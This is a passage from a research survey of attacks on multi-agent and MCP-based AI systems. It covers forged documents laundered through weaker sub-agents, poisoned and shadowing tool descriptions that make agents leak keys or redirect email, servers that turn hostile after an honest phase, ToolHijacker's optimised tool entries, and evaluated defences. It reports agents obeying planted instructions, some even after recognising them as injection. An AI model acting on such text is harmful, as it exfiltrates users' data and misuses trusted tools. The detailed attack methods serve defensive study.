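In July 2025, Trail of Bits rebuilt the original attack in Google's framework, using an orchestrator, a web agent and an agent that runs code. The company published working demonstrations, which show that the attack carries over to another framework, but it did not report how often the attack succeeded.

In one variation, the web agent can save user preferences. A first hostile page gets it to save a false preference for handing any code it finds straight to the code agent, without asking the user. The hijack happens later, when the user asks about a second page. Another variation gets past a guard model that checks only text arriving from the web. The attacker puts the instruction in the web address, after the `#` sign, and the user pastes the address into the request, so the guard never examines it.

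In November 2026, Wang and Mannby tested two current products. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 as its sub-agent, and Codex with two models from the GPT-5.6 family. They tested whether a forged document could make the system give a wrong answer, which covers laundering but not whether the orchestrator would go on to make a harmful call.

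The system had to answer 180 questions about invented facts from a store of files. Each store held the genuine record and at least one forgery. A careful reader could notice that the forgeries were dated before the record they supposedly corrected and lacked the reference line found in every genuine record. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180. The "combined" attack used several kinds of forgery together.

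| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | 122 | not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 | not tested |

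Delegating to an equally strong model did no measurable damage in the cases tested, and delegating over a store with no forgeries produced no errors in either product. The damage came from having a weaker model do the reading. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. The system still answered wrongly in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 where the report omitted the problem.

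In a separate comparison with identical wording, models adopted the false claim 85% of the time when it came as a sub-agent's tool result and 46% when it came as a peer's message.

Wang and Mannby's results support a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Haiku alone accepted the combined forgeries 136 times, against 75 for the whole system, so the orchestrator seems to have caught some of Haiku's errors. The strong models also made errors without delegating. Codex's orchestrator accepted the correction notice 172 times by itself. When the researchers removed both flaws from that notice, Claude Code failed on 175 facts without delegation and 173 with it. Delegation does harm when a strong model would have caught the forgery but a weak one does not.

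The results are also limited because the experimenters forced the systems to delegate, by removing the orchestrator's file tools in Claude Code and by instructing Codex to delegate. They therefore don't measure how often the products would delegate by choice. The attack also failed to transfer to a code repository, where a single search can check a claim. Explicit instructions to the reader failed wherever the experimenters tried them, as the older templates had in 2025.

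*The Capability Paradox* reports what looks like the opposite relationship. Its attack hides a harmful request inside a story suited to the system's line of work. Worker agents then pass the story to a manager in their reports. Across 42,000 trials with 12 manager models, the attack's average success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the workers became more capable.

The two results may be compatible. In Wang and Mannby's test, the sub-agent contributed to safety mainly by noticing a flaw in a document, which a better model does more often. If the request has no such flaw, a better sub-agent may write a clearer and more convincing report. If so, upgrading the sub-agents would protect against clumsy forgeries but could make well-written ones more likely to succeed.

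A stronger attacker can do much more. In *MASTRIKE*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built systems for finance, software engineering and customer management in which several agents check each sensitive action. Their attacker knows how the system is organised, sees the messages between agents, and can manipulate two of them, but not the one that holds the targeted tool. The attack succeeds if the system runs that tool. The success rate was 55.6% against systems running on GPT-5.5, 51.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.8% on Claude Opus 4.7. Four earlier multi-agent attacks, also given two agents, averaged between 0% and 19.4%.

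MASTRIKE's advantage lies in choosing which agents to compromise and making their stories agree. It chooses them with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result. Let A be the set of all agents and v(C) the attack success rate when the attacker controls the group C. Agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (|A| − |C| − 1)! / |A|!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

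where the sum runs over every group C that leaves out i. The last bracket is the increase in success from adding i to the group, and the weights average that increase over every order in which the attacker could take over the agents.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack never works when no agent is compromised, works 10% of the time when either one of two agents is, and works 60% of the time when both are. An agent adds 10 points if it is compromised first and 50 if it is compromised second, so each agent's Shapley value is the average of the two, 30 points. A second measure is how much the success rate with both agents compromised exceeds the sum of their separate effects, here 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 points. Xu and colleagues use both measures because two agents that are each influential alone may add little to each other's effect.

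One of their finance cases shows how agreement between agents can defeat a check. An attacker using an unfamiliar device asks to reset a customer's online password. The compromised identity agent accepts made-up evidence, and the compromised device agent marks the session as trusted. A third, uncompromised agent flags the activity as risky, but the account agent treats the other approvals as sufficient and resets the password. As in the 2025 runs, an agent flagged the problem, but no rule made its warning binding.

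The attacker in this experiment controls two agents and also sends the request, whereas Triedman's attacker only had to plant content where an agent would read it. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of what happens after a first hijack has succeeded, and its rates are not a replication of the 2025 results.

### Defences on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy, in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared several attack routes into one system and several defences against them. The system processes financial documents with an orchestrator and five specialist agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The attacker controls some of the content the system reads, but none of the agents. An attack succeeds if the agent it targets acts outside its permitted scope.

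The 14 routes of attack fall into four groups. Attacks through tool outputs, such as a poisoned document or a hostile tool description, succeeded 43% of the time. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. One of these imitates the format of a system message, and another is so long that it pushes the receiver's instructions out of its context. Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, such as sending a job to the wrong agent or preventing a compromised job from ending, succeeded 28% of the time. Direct attacks by the user succeeded 19% of the time.

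These rates are closer to a worst case among three older models than to the rate for a typical system. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the result from whichever model gave the highest rate. They also rewrote attack texts that failed in early rounds.

They then tried four defences separately and together:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator manipulation |
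|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defence works mainly on one kind of attack, which is a good reason to use several. All four together added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow. The paper reports an overall figure of 4.2% with all four defences, but its table implies about 3.2%. This is the average weighted by the number of routes in each group, (3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14. The same calculation on the table's first row gives about 31%, which matches the paper's starting rate.

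The row for the filters is odd because they cut attacks through tool outputs by more than three quarters but had no effect on attacks through messages between agents. The filters inspect every message that enters or leaves an agent, and they include a classifier trained to detect instructions. Perhaps the classifier misses instructions in an agent's report because they look too much like normal teamwork. If so, the defence would be weakest where laundering happens.

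The result for signed messages is harder to accept. A cryptographic signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Paul and Nandy attribute the drop from 31% to 2.8% to the fact that injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But a laundering attack doesn't require forgery. The file agent in the office system really did send the false error report, and would have signed it with its own key. The record of origin might help if the orchestrator refused to run any script that traced back to an outside file. The defense would then come from that rule, and the signature would only protect the record from tampering.

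*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with no central orchestrator. Each agent does the part of a task it can handle, decides what remains, and sends that to another agent of its choice. A malicious agent can rewrite the task, alter the list of completed work, or declare itself coordinator so that everything must pass through it. In the paper's tests, a single malicious agent caused up to 100% of tasks to fail.

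Their protocol produces a signed record of every action, which exposes tampering and shows which agent did what. An agent can still follow the protocol while attacking, for example by signing and sending a false result. To catch such attacks, Laws and colleagues add an auditor that uses a language model to read the record and judge whether the actions made sense. The protocol and auditor together detected 98% of attacks and blamed the right agent. Because the audit happens after the actions, it can identify the agent to remove but cannot reverse an email or payment that has already been sent.

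Limits on each agent's tools can block a tool call before it runs. In Paul and Nandy's system, the retrieval agent cannot run code even if an attacker controls it completely, because the infrastructure rejects the call. This stopped every attempt they saw to use a tool outside an agent's role. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a study of how one injection spreads through a network of sub-agents, proposes a similar control, a registry of the resources each role may use. But role limits still left attacks through messages at 31%, and they would not have protected the office system, because its script agent is allowed to run scripts and the hijacked orchestrator asked it to.

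To stop that call, the software needs a record of what led to it. Trail of Bits recommends that the orchestration layer attach a source to each input, extend that record as the input moves between agents, and check the chain of commands before running anything. The check should not depend on a model's judgement. In the office system, it could block any path from an outside file to `run_script`, however reasonable the file agent's report sounded. It would also occasionally block a script needed to fix a real error, unless a person approved it. Architectures that separate control from data face the same trade-off.

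## April 2025: poisoned tool descriptions steer agents before any tool runs

Control-flow hijacking starts when an agent opens a hostile file or web page, but an attacker can also reach the agent earlier, while it is loading its list of tools. Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, described this kind of attack in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. The attacker runs an MCP server and hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The hostile tools in *From Allies to Adversaries*, a few months earlier, could do nothing until the model called them, but a poisoned description can work even if the model never calls its tool.

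### Two experiments on Cursor

Invariant Labs ran both of its experiments on the code editor Cursor. The first used a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a free-text note. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read certain private files, copy them into the note and not tell the user. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file and a private login key, and sent both to the attacker's server along with the numbers.

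In the second experiment, Cursor was connected to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a hostile one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description now included a false rule that the email tool had to send all mail to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs called this shadowing.

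The first attack works only if the agent calls the hostile tool, because the stolen files leave through that tool's argument. Shadowing only requires the hostile tool to be in the agent's tool list, since the harm happens through another server's tool, which still works as its developer intended.

### Why listing a tool is enough

Suppose the Oslo agent, which already has `get_weather` and `send_email`, connects to a new server that offers `convert_units`.

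1. The host sends the new server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns the name, description and argument schema of `convert_units`. The description includes a false rule that every email needs a copy sent to an archive address.
3. The host puts this description into the model's context, next to the descriptions of the weather and email tools.
4. The user asks for the Oslo weather by email.
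5. The model calls `get_weather` and gets the temperature.
6. The model calls `send_email` and adds the archive address to the recipients.
7. The dispatcher finds a valid call to a known tool, and runs it.

The agent never called `convert_units`, and MCP kept the two servers separate throughout. Their descriptions appeared together only in the model's context, where the model could not reliably detect that a rule about email came from a server with no authority over email.

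Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls this "line jumping" because the server influences the model before the user has a tool call to approve. The programmer Simon Willison saw the disclosure as another example of the confused deputy problem, in which a stranger's text gets the agent to misuse its permission to send mail.

### What the user sees

Asking the user to confirm each call is a weak defence here. At step 6, the user sees a request to run `send_email`, the trusted tool they asked for. Only the extra address is wrong, and the application may not show it. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor's confirmation box simplified the call, and even the expanded view hid the stolen login key.

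A user who notices the address still has little evidence of the cause. The log shows calls to the weather and email tools, so the email server appears to be at fault. The cause is actually in the description of a tool that the agent never used, and many applications did not show users the full descriptions.

Reading every description before approving a server would help, but the server can change a description after approval. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to attackers uploading a harmless software package and later adding malicious code. If the new description also shadows a trusted tool, the hostile server may never appear in the log.

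*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool is still the one the user approved. The client could pin the approved description by storing its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the text does. Pinning is one of several registry defences, but it covers only the description. A server can load its code from somewhere else each time it runs, so the tool's behaviour may change while the description and its hash stay the same.

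### MCPTox: how often models obey

The Cursor experiments showed that tool poisoning was possible, but not how often it worked. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., August 2025) tested it on 20 model settings, adding poisoned tools alongside the 353 genuine tools on 45 real MCP servers. The paper gives a total of 1,348 test cases, although its counts for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which reused the data, also reports 1,497.

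The attacks work as follows:

- Precondition. The user asks for something the poisoned tool claims to do, such as telling the time. Its description makes an unrelated action, such as reading a private file, a condition of using it.
- Background rule. The poisoned tool poses as something like a security check, and its description attaches an extra action to every file operation.
- Changed argument. The description contains a rule that alters another tool's call, for example by replacing the recipient of an email.

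For each case, the researchers gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded the calls it wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because it would be easier to notice. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, so the success rate leaves out some cases where the description influenced the agent.

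In every attack scored as a success, text attached to one tool changed how the agent used another, so MCPTox directly tests spread between tools. It does not measure actual damage, because the team scored the calls without checking what they would have done when run.

The average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. Attacks that changed an argument worked best, at 46.7%, compared with 26.7% for attacks that used background rules, perhaps because the agent still makes the call the user asked for, with only one value wrong. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a separate study, reports success rates above 70% for its own shadowing attack.

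Older injection texts rarely worked when placed in tool descriptions. Wang, Gao and colleagues moved InjecAgent's instructions from tool results into tool descriptions and tested them on the small model Qwen3-8B. The instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for the MCPTox attacks. A bare order in a tool result stands out because it is the latest thing the model has read. A description sits in a long list, and the InjecAgent instructions didn't specify when the model should carry them out. Low InjecAgent scores are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a poisoned description.

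### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Wang, Gao and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more susceptible, because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence is from the Qwen3 family, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off:

| Qwen3 model | Success with reasoning | Success without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14B | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32B | 58.5% | 23.7% |
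| 235B | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every size. The evidence for an effect of size is less convincing. The 14B model did better than the 8B model, and the 235B model did better than the 32B model. The pattern is even weaker across model families, since Phi-4, a fairly small model, was about twice as susceptible as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Later results don't support a general rule. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attacks on 18 models, using eleven agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface. The overall success rate was 22.9%. These are some of the rates by model:

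| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newer Claude models are more capable and far more resistant than Sonnet 4.5. Mistral Large 3, by contrast, is less resistant than both its predecessor and a much smaller Mistral model. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each company has invested in safety training. That fits the results, but they did not measure the investment.

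Refusals also became more common. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, however, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway.

The figure for Fable 5 excludes runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the model before it produced any output. The researchers treated these runs as errors. If all of them had been successful attacks, which is very unlikely, the rate would be 13.5%.

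*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also tested the same attacks on older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), in a system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Of five attacks that relied on the wording of a description, three were less successful on average against the newer models and two were equally successful. Results varied widely among the newer models, with one attack never working on Opus 4.6 but working 72% of the time on Gemini. Attacks that exploited the protocol instead still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on the newer models.

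Comparing a single model across studies is much less reliable because the attacks, tools and scoring all vary. DeepSeek-R1 was the second most susceptible setting in MCPTox, at 70.9%, but one of the most resistant in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. GPT-4o mini's rate was 61.8% in MCPTox, 54.0% when the *MCP-ITP* team reran MCPTox's attacks, and 25.0% for the tool poisoning in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026).

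Fixed sets of attacks probably also make the models look more resistant than they are. *MCP-ITP* describes a program that automatically rewrites poisoned descriptions, which raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 54.0% to 72.5%. Nobody in these studies tried as hard to find descriptions that would fool Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 specifically.

### What the frameworks contributed

Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code of every framework they tested to see whether it gave any protection, and found none that checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine of the twelve configurations had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%.

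The exceptions came from features that had other purposes. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that copied a trusted tool's name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed, although the models still wrote them. The rate was highest in smolagents (34.4%), which presents tools to the model as code. The researchers reported the lack of checks to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

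Unlike MCPTox, this experiment executed the tool calls. The researchers planted a secret in a file and set up a harmless server to stand in for the attacker's. Of 2,113 successful attacks, 742 resulted in a request to the stand-in, and 255 of those requests contained the secret. Only the trusted server's web tools could reach the stand-in, so in all 742 cases a hostile description led the agent to misuse a trusted tool. In another 1,067, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools, which were dummies that sent nothing. Those cases look more like Invariant Labs' first experiment, where the hostile tool itself does the harm.

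### A tool that offers to help

A tool description can redirect an agent without containing any suspicious instruction. An agent often has tools from many developers, and their descriptions also influence the order in which it runs them. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), first released in the same month as the Invariant Labs post, studied tools that get into a workflow because they are described as helping with another tool's job.

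One of their targets was a financial news tool that needs a company's stock symbol, such as AAPL for Apple. The researchers added a hostile tool that converts company names into symbols. When a user asked for news about a company, the agent called the converter before the news tool, even though the model could have supplied the symbol itself. This was apparently because agents tend to use outside sources over the model's own knowledge. Other hostile tools were described as checking the format of another tool's input or output.

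The paper defines this kind of hijacking as a change in the probability of the agent's choice. Let S be the agent's context, T* the set of tools it would be most likely to choose, and t the hostile tool. The hijack works if

Pr(T* ∪ {t} | S) ≥ Pr(T* | S) + ε, with ε > 0

The agent is more likely to choose its usual tools plus the hostile one than its usual tools alone. The attack must also keep the outcome close in meaning to what the user would otherwise have got, so that nothing looks out of place.

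Once the hostile tool is in the workflow, it can do two things:

- Harvesting means collecting data that belongs to another tool's work. In one demonstration, a tool offered to check that the location in a travel request was correct, and had an argument for the user's current address. The agent filled it in whenever it knew the address.
- Polluting means changing another tool's input or output. A tool that ran before a video search could swap the search terms. A tool that claimed to validate stock data ran afterwards and raised the price by 10%.

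The team then built a program, Chord, to generate and test a malicious helper tool for any tool. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, and managed to run 66 of them. They left out tools that needed a paid account or a complicated set-up, so the 66 are not a random sample.

| Framework | Tools tested | Hijacked | Data harvested | Results polluted |
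|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 66 | 50 | 48 | 45 |

A tool counts as exposed if the attack worked at least once in five rounds, with the helper placed either before or after the tool. This threshold is low, but many of the attacks far exceeded it. Among the hijacked tools, the median success rate was 100% when the helper ran first. When it ran afterwards, the median was 60% for LangChain and 80% for LlamaIndex. Half of the polluted tools were polluted in at least two of the five rounds.

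These 50 tools are "exposed" because of how the agent combines tools, not because they contain a bug. It was reasonable for the news tool to require a stock symbol, and its developer could not have prevented the attack by fixing the code. Li, Cui and colleagues therefore show spread between tools as clearly as MCPTox does, but their attack leaves different evidence. The hostile helper does run, so it appears in the log, where a tool that converts company names looks like a sensible step.

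Scanning descriptions for commands would miss the converter, whose description only offers a service. Some tools also fetch their descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts, so an auditor who reads the published code would see a harmless general description, as with a rug pull. Li, Cui and colleagues also rewrote descriptions so that agents would choose a tool over similar ones, which is the aim of ToolHijacker, another attack from April 2025.

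### Servers that behave well at first

A server can keep its description honest and change its results. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, studied servers that answer correctly until the agent has made a certain number of calls. If rₜ is the correct result at call t, N is the switching point and A is the attacker's alteration, the server returns

rₜ when t < N, and A(rₜ) when t ≥ N

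Anyone who tests the server with fewer than N calls will find nothing wrong. Scanners that read tool descriptions will also find nothing, because the description never changes. An attacker can also delay the malicious behavior until a later release. One email server found in 2025 had fifteen clean releases before the malicious one.

The benchmark has 360 cases, with ten tasks for each combination of nine kinds of alteration and four areas, such as financial analysis and web browsing. An attack succeeds if the agent's final answer adopts the false value, and fails if the agent answers correctly or points out the manipulation. The average success rate across six models was 69.5%, ranging only from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1.

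Some of the nine attacks were almost certain to succeed. In one, the server stops returning data, which worked 94% to 100% of the time because the agent had no other source. Another returns real data about the wrong company or place, and worked 80% to 95% of the time. Attempts to make the agent seek secrets outside the task succeeded in at most 11.4% of cases on any model.

Claude Opus 4.8 followed poisoned descriptions in 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs, but staged false results deceived it 70.9% of the time. A model can learn to distrust orders in a tool description, but a false result, such as a false share price, contains no order and comes in response to the agent's own request.

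Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase disarms the agent, and that models would refuse the same manipulation much more easily on the first call. They report no results for a server that lies from the start, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the effect comes from earned trust and how much from the ordinary habit of believing tools. That habit was strong in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), where Claude Opus 5 adopted a planted false code in 14 of 24 trials when it arrived as a tool result, but in none of the 22 scorable trials when it appeared as a plain statement in an earlier assistant message. Changing the form of the message made this large difference without any change in the source's record of honesty.

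The honest phase helps the attacker get through testing, but it also gives a defender examples of the server's normal answers. The team's monitor, SHIELD, learns from these and blocks later answers that differ from them. It reduced the average attack success rate to 42.7%. It was much less effective against attacks that return genuine data about the wrong subject, because such data looks normal. Their success rate fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%.

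TrustShiftProbe mainly provides evidence about a single bad source. Each agent had only one server, so the study could not show one server corrupting another. The closest test was an attack that spread data theft over a series of calls. Its success rate ranged from zero on GPT-5 to 54.8% on Opus 4.8, a much wider range than for the false results.

### Descriptions that are simply wrong

An inaccurate tool description can also cause an agent to make mistakes, even without an attacker. In *Don’t believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examine how agents behave when a tool's documentation misleads them. They note that MCP does not require the description to match the code and that many servers run with broad privileges on the user's system.

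Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how common the problem is. They write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its side effects, and call a tool inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed)

Under the second condition, the tool has at least one effect that its description leaves out. An example is a weather tool that also saves the city, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm, but the user doesn't know that the tool keeps a history, and the model has no information about it either.

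Researchers checked 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% had descriptions inconsistent with their code. Most often, the description overstated what the code could do. A language model made these judgements. To reduce its tendency to agree with whatever a question suggested, the researchers asked it both whether the description matched the code and whether it didn't, then had it resolve any conflict between the two answers.

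Careless writing accounts for some of this. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) covers 10,831 servers and reports 3,449 cases where an argument's stated meaning did not match the schema or the code, and 7,894 cases of repeated tool names.

Most of this harm comes from one tool alone. If a tool described as a file search actually deletes files, a user who approves each call will see only a request to search. An attacker could write such a description on purpose, and Shi and colleagues warn that mismatches between description and code can make tool poisoning easier. But comparing descriptions with code would not reliably catch poisoning. The code of Invariant Labs' adding tool did add two numbers, as described, but its description also contained instructions that redirected the user's email.

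## April 2025: one malicious entry wins selection from a tool library

An agent with thousands of tools loads only a few for each request, so a poisoned description has no effect unless its tool is among them. The model must then choose that tool over the others. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, April 2025) showed that an attack called ToolHijacker could usually meet both conditions with a single entry, even when the attacker could not see the library or the software that searches it. The paper appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2026.

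### Retrieval, then selection

Suppose a library D holds n tool documents, d₁ to dₙ, each with a name and a description. When a task q arrives, a retriever ranks the documents by their similarity to q, as in *From Allies to Adversaries*, and keeps the top k:

Dₖ = the k documents d in D with the highest Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d))

Here f_q and f_d convert the task and the documents into the vectors being compared. A model E then reads the task and the k documents, and names one tool, d*:

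E(q, Dₖ) = d*

Take the request "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?", a library of five tools with invented similarity scores, and k = 3:

| Tool | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|
| `get_weather` | 0.82 |
| `get_forecast` | 0.79 |
| `get_tides` | 0.64 |
| `convert_units` | 0.41 |
| `send_email` | 0.22 |

The model sees the weather, forecast and tide tools. An attacker now publishes `rain_check`, whose description scores 0.71. It takes third place and `get_tides` drops out. The two best tools are still there, so the model must also prefer `rain_check` to them. The attack's overall success rate is

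P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen, if retrieved)

If `rain_check` reaches the top three for 90 of 100 ways of asking about rain, and the model picks it in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

### Rehearsing on a substitute

ToolHijacker's attacker knows the kind of task to target, such as weather questions, but does not know how users will phrase their requests. The attacker also can't see the other tools, the value of k, the retriever or the model, and can't send test queries to the system.

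The attacker therefore builds a substitute system, with sample requests written by an LLM, stand-in tool documents, a stand-in retriever and a stand-in model. Marking the substitutes with a prime, and writing m′ for the number of sample requests, the aim is to find the entry t that maximises

(1/m′) Σᵢ 𝟙[E′(qᵢ, Top-k′(qᵢ; D′ ∪ {t})) = t]

The bracket equals 1 if the substitute system picks the attacker's tool for request qᵢ and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of sample requests for which the system picks that tool. The main experiments used only five sample requests for each task.

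This score is hard to optimise directly because most small changes to the text leave it unchanged. Shi's team split the description into two parts, R and S, where R gets the entry retrieved and S gets it chosen. They had two ways of writing them:

- The gradient-free method needs only ordinary access to LLMs. A model writes R as a general account of a tool that could handle all the sample requests, which works because a description of what a tool does tends to resemble requests for it. For S, one model proposes variants and the stand-in model chooses among the tools. A program keeps the variants that win most often and uses the results to guide the next round.
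- The gradient-based method uses the internal calculations of open models. It finds word-level changes that bring R closer to the sample requests, and changes to S that make the stand-in model more likely to output the tool's name. It also penalises unnatural text.

### Results on eight models

The researchers tested two libraries, MetaTool with 199 genuine tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each library, they chose seven tasks, wrote one malicious entry per task and tried 100 phrasings of each request, so each figure below is an average over 700 requests but only seven malicious entries.

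| Target model | MetaTool, gradient-free | MetaTool, gradient-based | ToolBench, gradient-free | ToolBench, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.00% | 99.71% | 93.29% | 94.43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.14% | 100% | 77.88% | 96.00% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.14% | 96.14% | 77.57% | 91.57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.71% | 99.14% | 89.00% | 96.29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.43% | 79.00% | 79.57% | 70.00% |
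| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.43% | 92.86% | 92.00% | 88.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.00% | 91.57% | 78.57% | 89.86% |
| GPT-4o | 96.43% | 91.86% | 85.14% | 84.43% |

The lowest rate was 70%, on Claude 3 Haiku. Without an attack, the models chose a suitable tool at least 96% of the time, except for Llama 3 8B on ToolBench (86.71%).

The larger library offered little protection. The retriever returned the gradient-free entry for every MetaTool request and for 95.14% of ToolBench requests. GPT-4o chose the entry for 85.14% of ToolBench requests, or about 89% of the time when the retriever returned it. Attackers without knowledge of the retriever did far worse in *From Allies to Adversaries*, but ToolHijacker's attack may have been easier because each entry targets one narrow task.

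Five older types of handwritten injection, placed in a tool description, did much worse. They succeeded at most 32.14% of the time on GPT-4o, largely because the retriever seldom picked descriptions with so little about the task. PoisonedRAG, an attack adapted from document search, reached 37.29% on MetaTool and 80.00% on ToolBench, the larger library, where ToolHijacker led it by only about five points.

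### Which parts of the attack mattered

Further experiments, mostly on GPT-4o with a single MetaTool task, tested the parts of the description separately. With R alone, the gradient-free entry was always on the short list, but GPT-4o chose it in only 5% of cases. With S alone, it was on the short list in 65% of cases and chosen in 63%, so GPT-4o chose it nearly every time it appeared there. With the full description, GPT-4o chose it in 99% of cases, and that figure was the same with all four retrievers tested, one from OpenAI and three open ones.

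Limiting the retriever to one tool helped the defender slightly. The gradient-free attack's success rate fell to 89%, because a genuine tool sometimes matched the request better. The attack was also less successful if the attacker developed the entry against too few competing tools. MetaTool has four or five suitable tools for each task. When entries were developed against only one competing tool, their success rate fell by 16 percentage points (gradient-free) or 50 points (gradient-based) as the retriever's list grew from one tool to five.

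The gradient-free method is probably the more practical threat. With only one sample request to work from, it succeeded at least 92% of the time, compared with 32% for the gradient-based method. It also depended less on the choice of stand-in model. When the attacker developed the attack on the older Llama 2 7B, the gradient-free method succeeded at least 70% of the time on every target, while the gradient-based method fell to 34% on Llama 3 70B. An attacker therefore gains little from access to a model's internals.

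The selection test somewhat favoured the attacker. Its prompt told the model to choose one tool and output only its name, so the model could not decline or reason in writing first. All eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 resist poisoned descriptions much better. However, they often do so by recognising a suspicious instruction, and a ToolHijacker entry may read like an ordinary description of a useful tool.

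The test also ended once the model named a tool. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, list three conditions for real harm: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does something malicious. ToolHijacker establishes only that the agent selects it. But Hu's team had LLMs write working malicious tools for only one to four cents each, and existing scanners missed many of them and raised many false alarms.

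### Defences that look for orders

Shi and colleagues tested five defences, two that retrain the model and three that scan the text. StruQ separates the developer's prompt from outside data and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. On MetaTool, the StruQ model chose the tool planted by the gradient-free attack 99.71% of the time and a correct tool 0.14% of the time. SecAlign trains a model to prefer safe responses to injected text, and its model chose the planted tool slightly less often, 96.71% of the time. These models differ from the eight in the table, so the StruQ figure doesn't mean that the defence made GPT-4o easier to attack.

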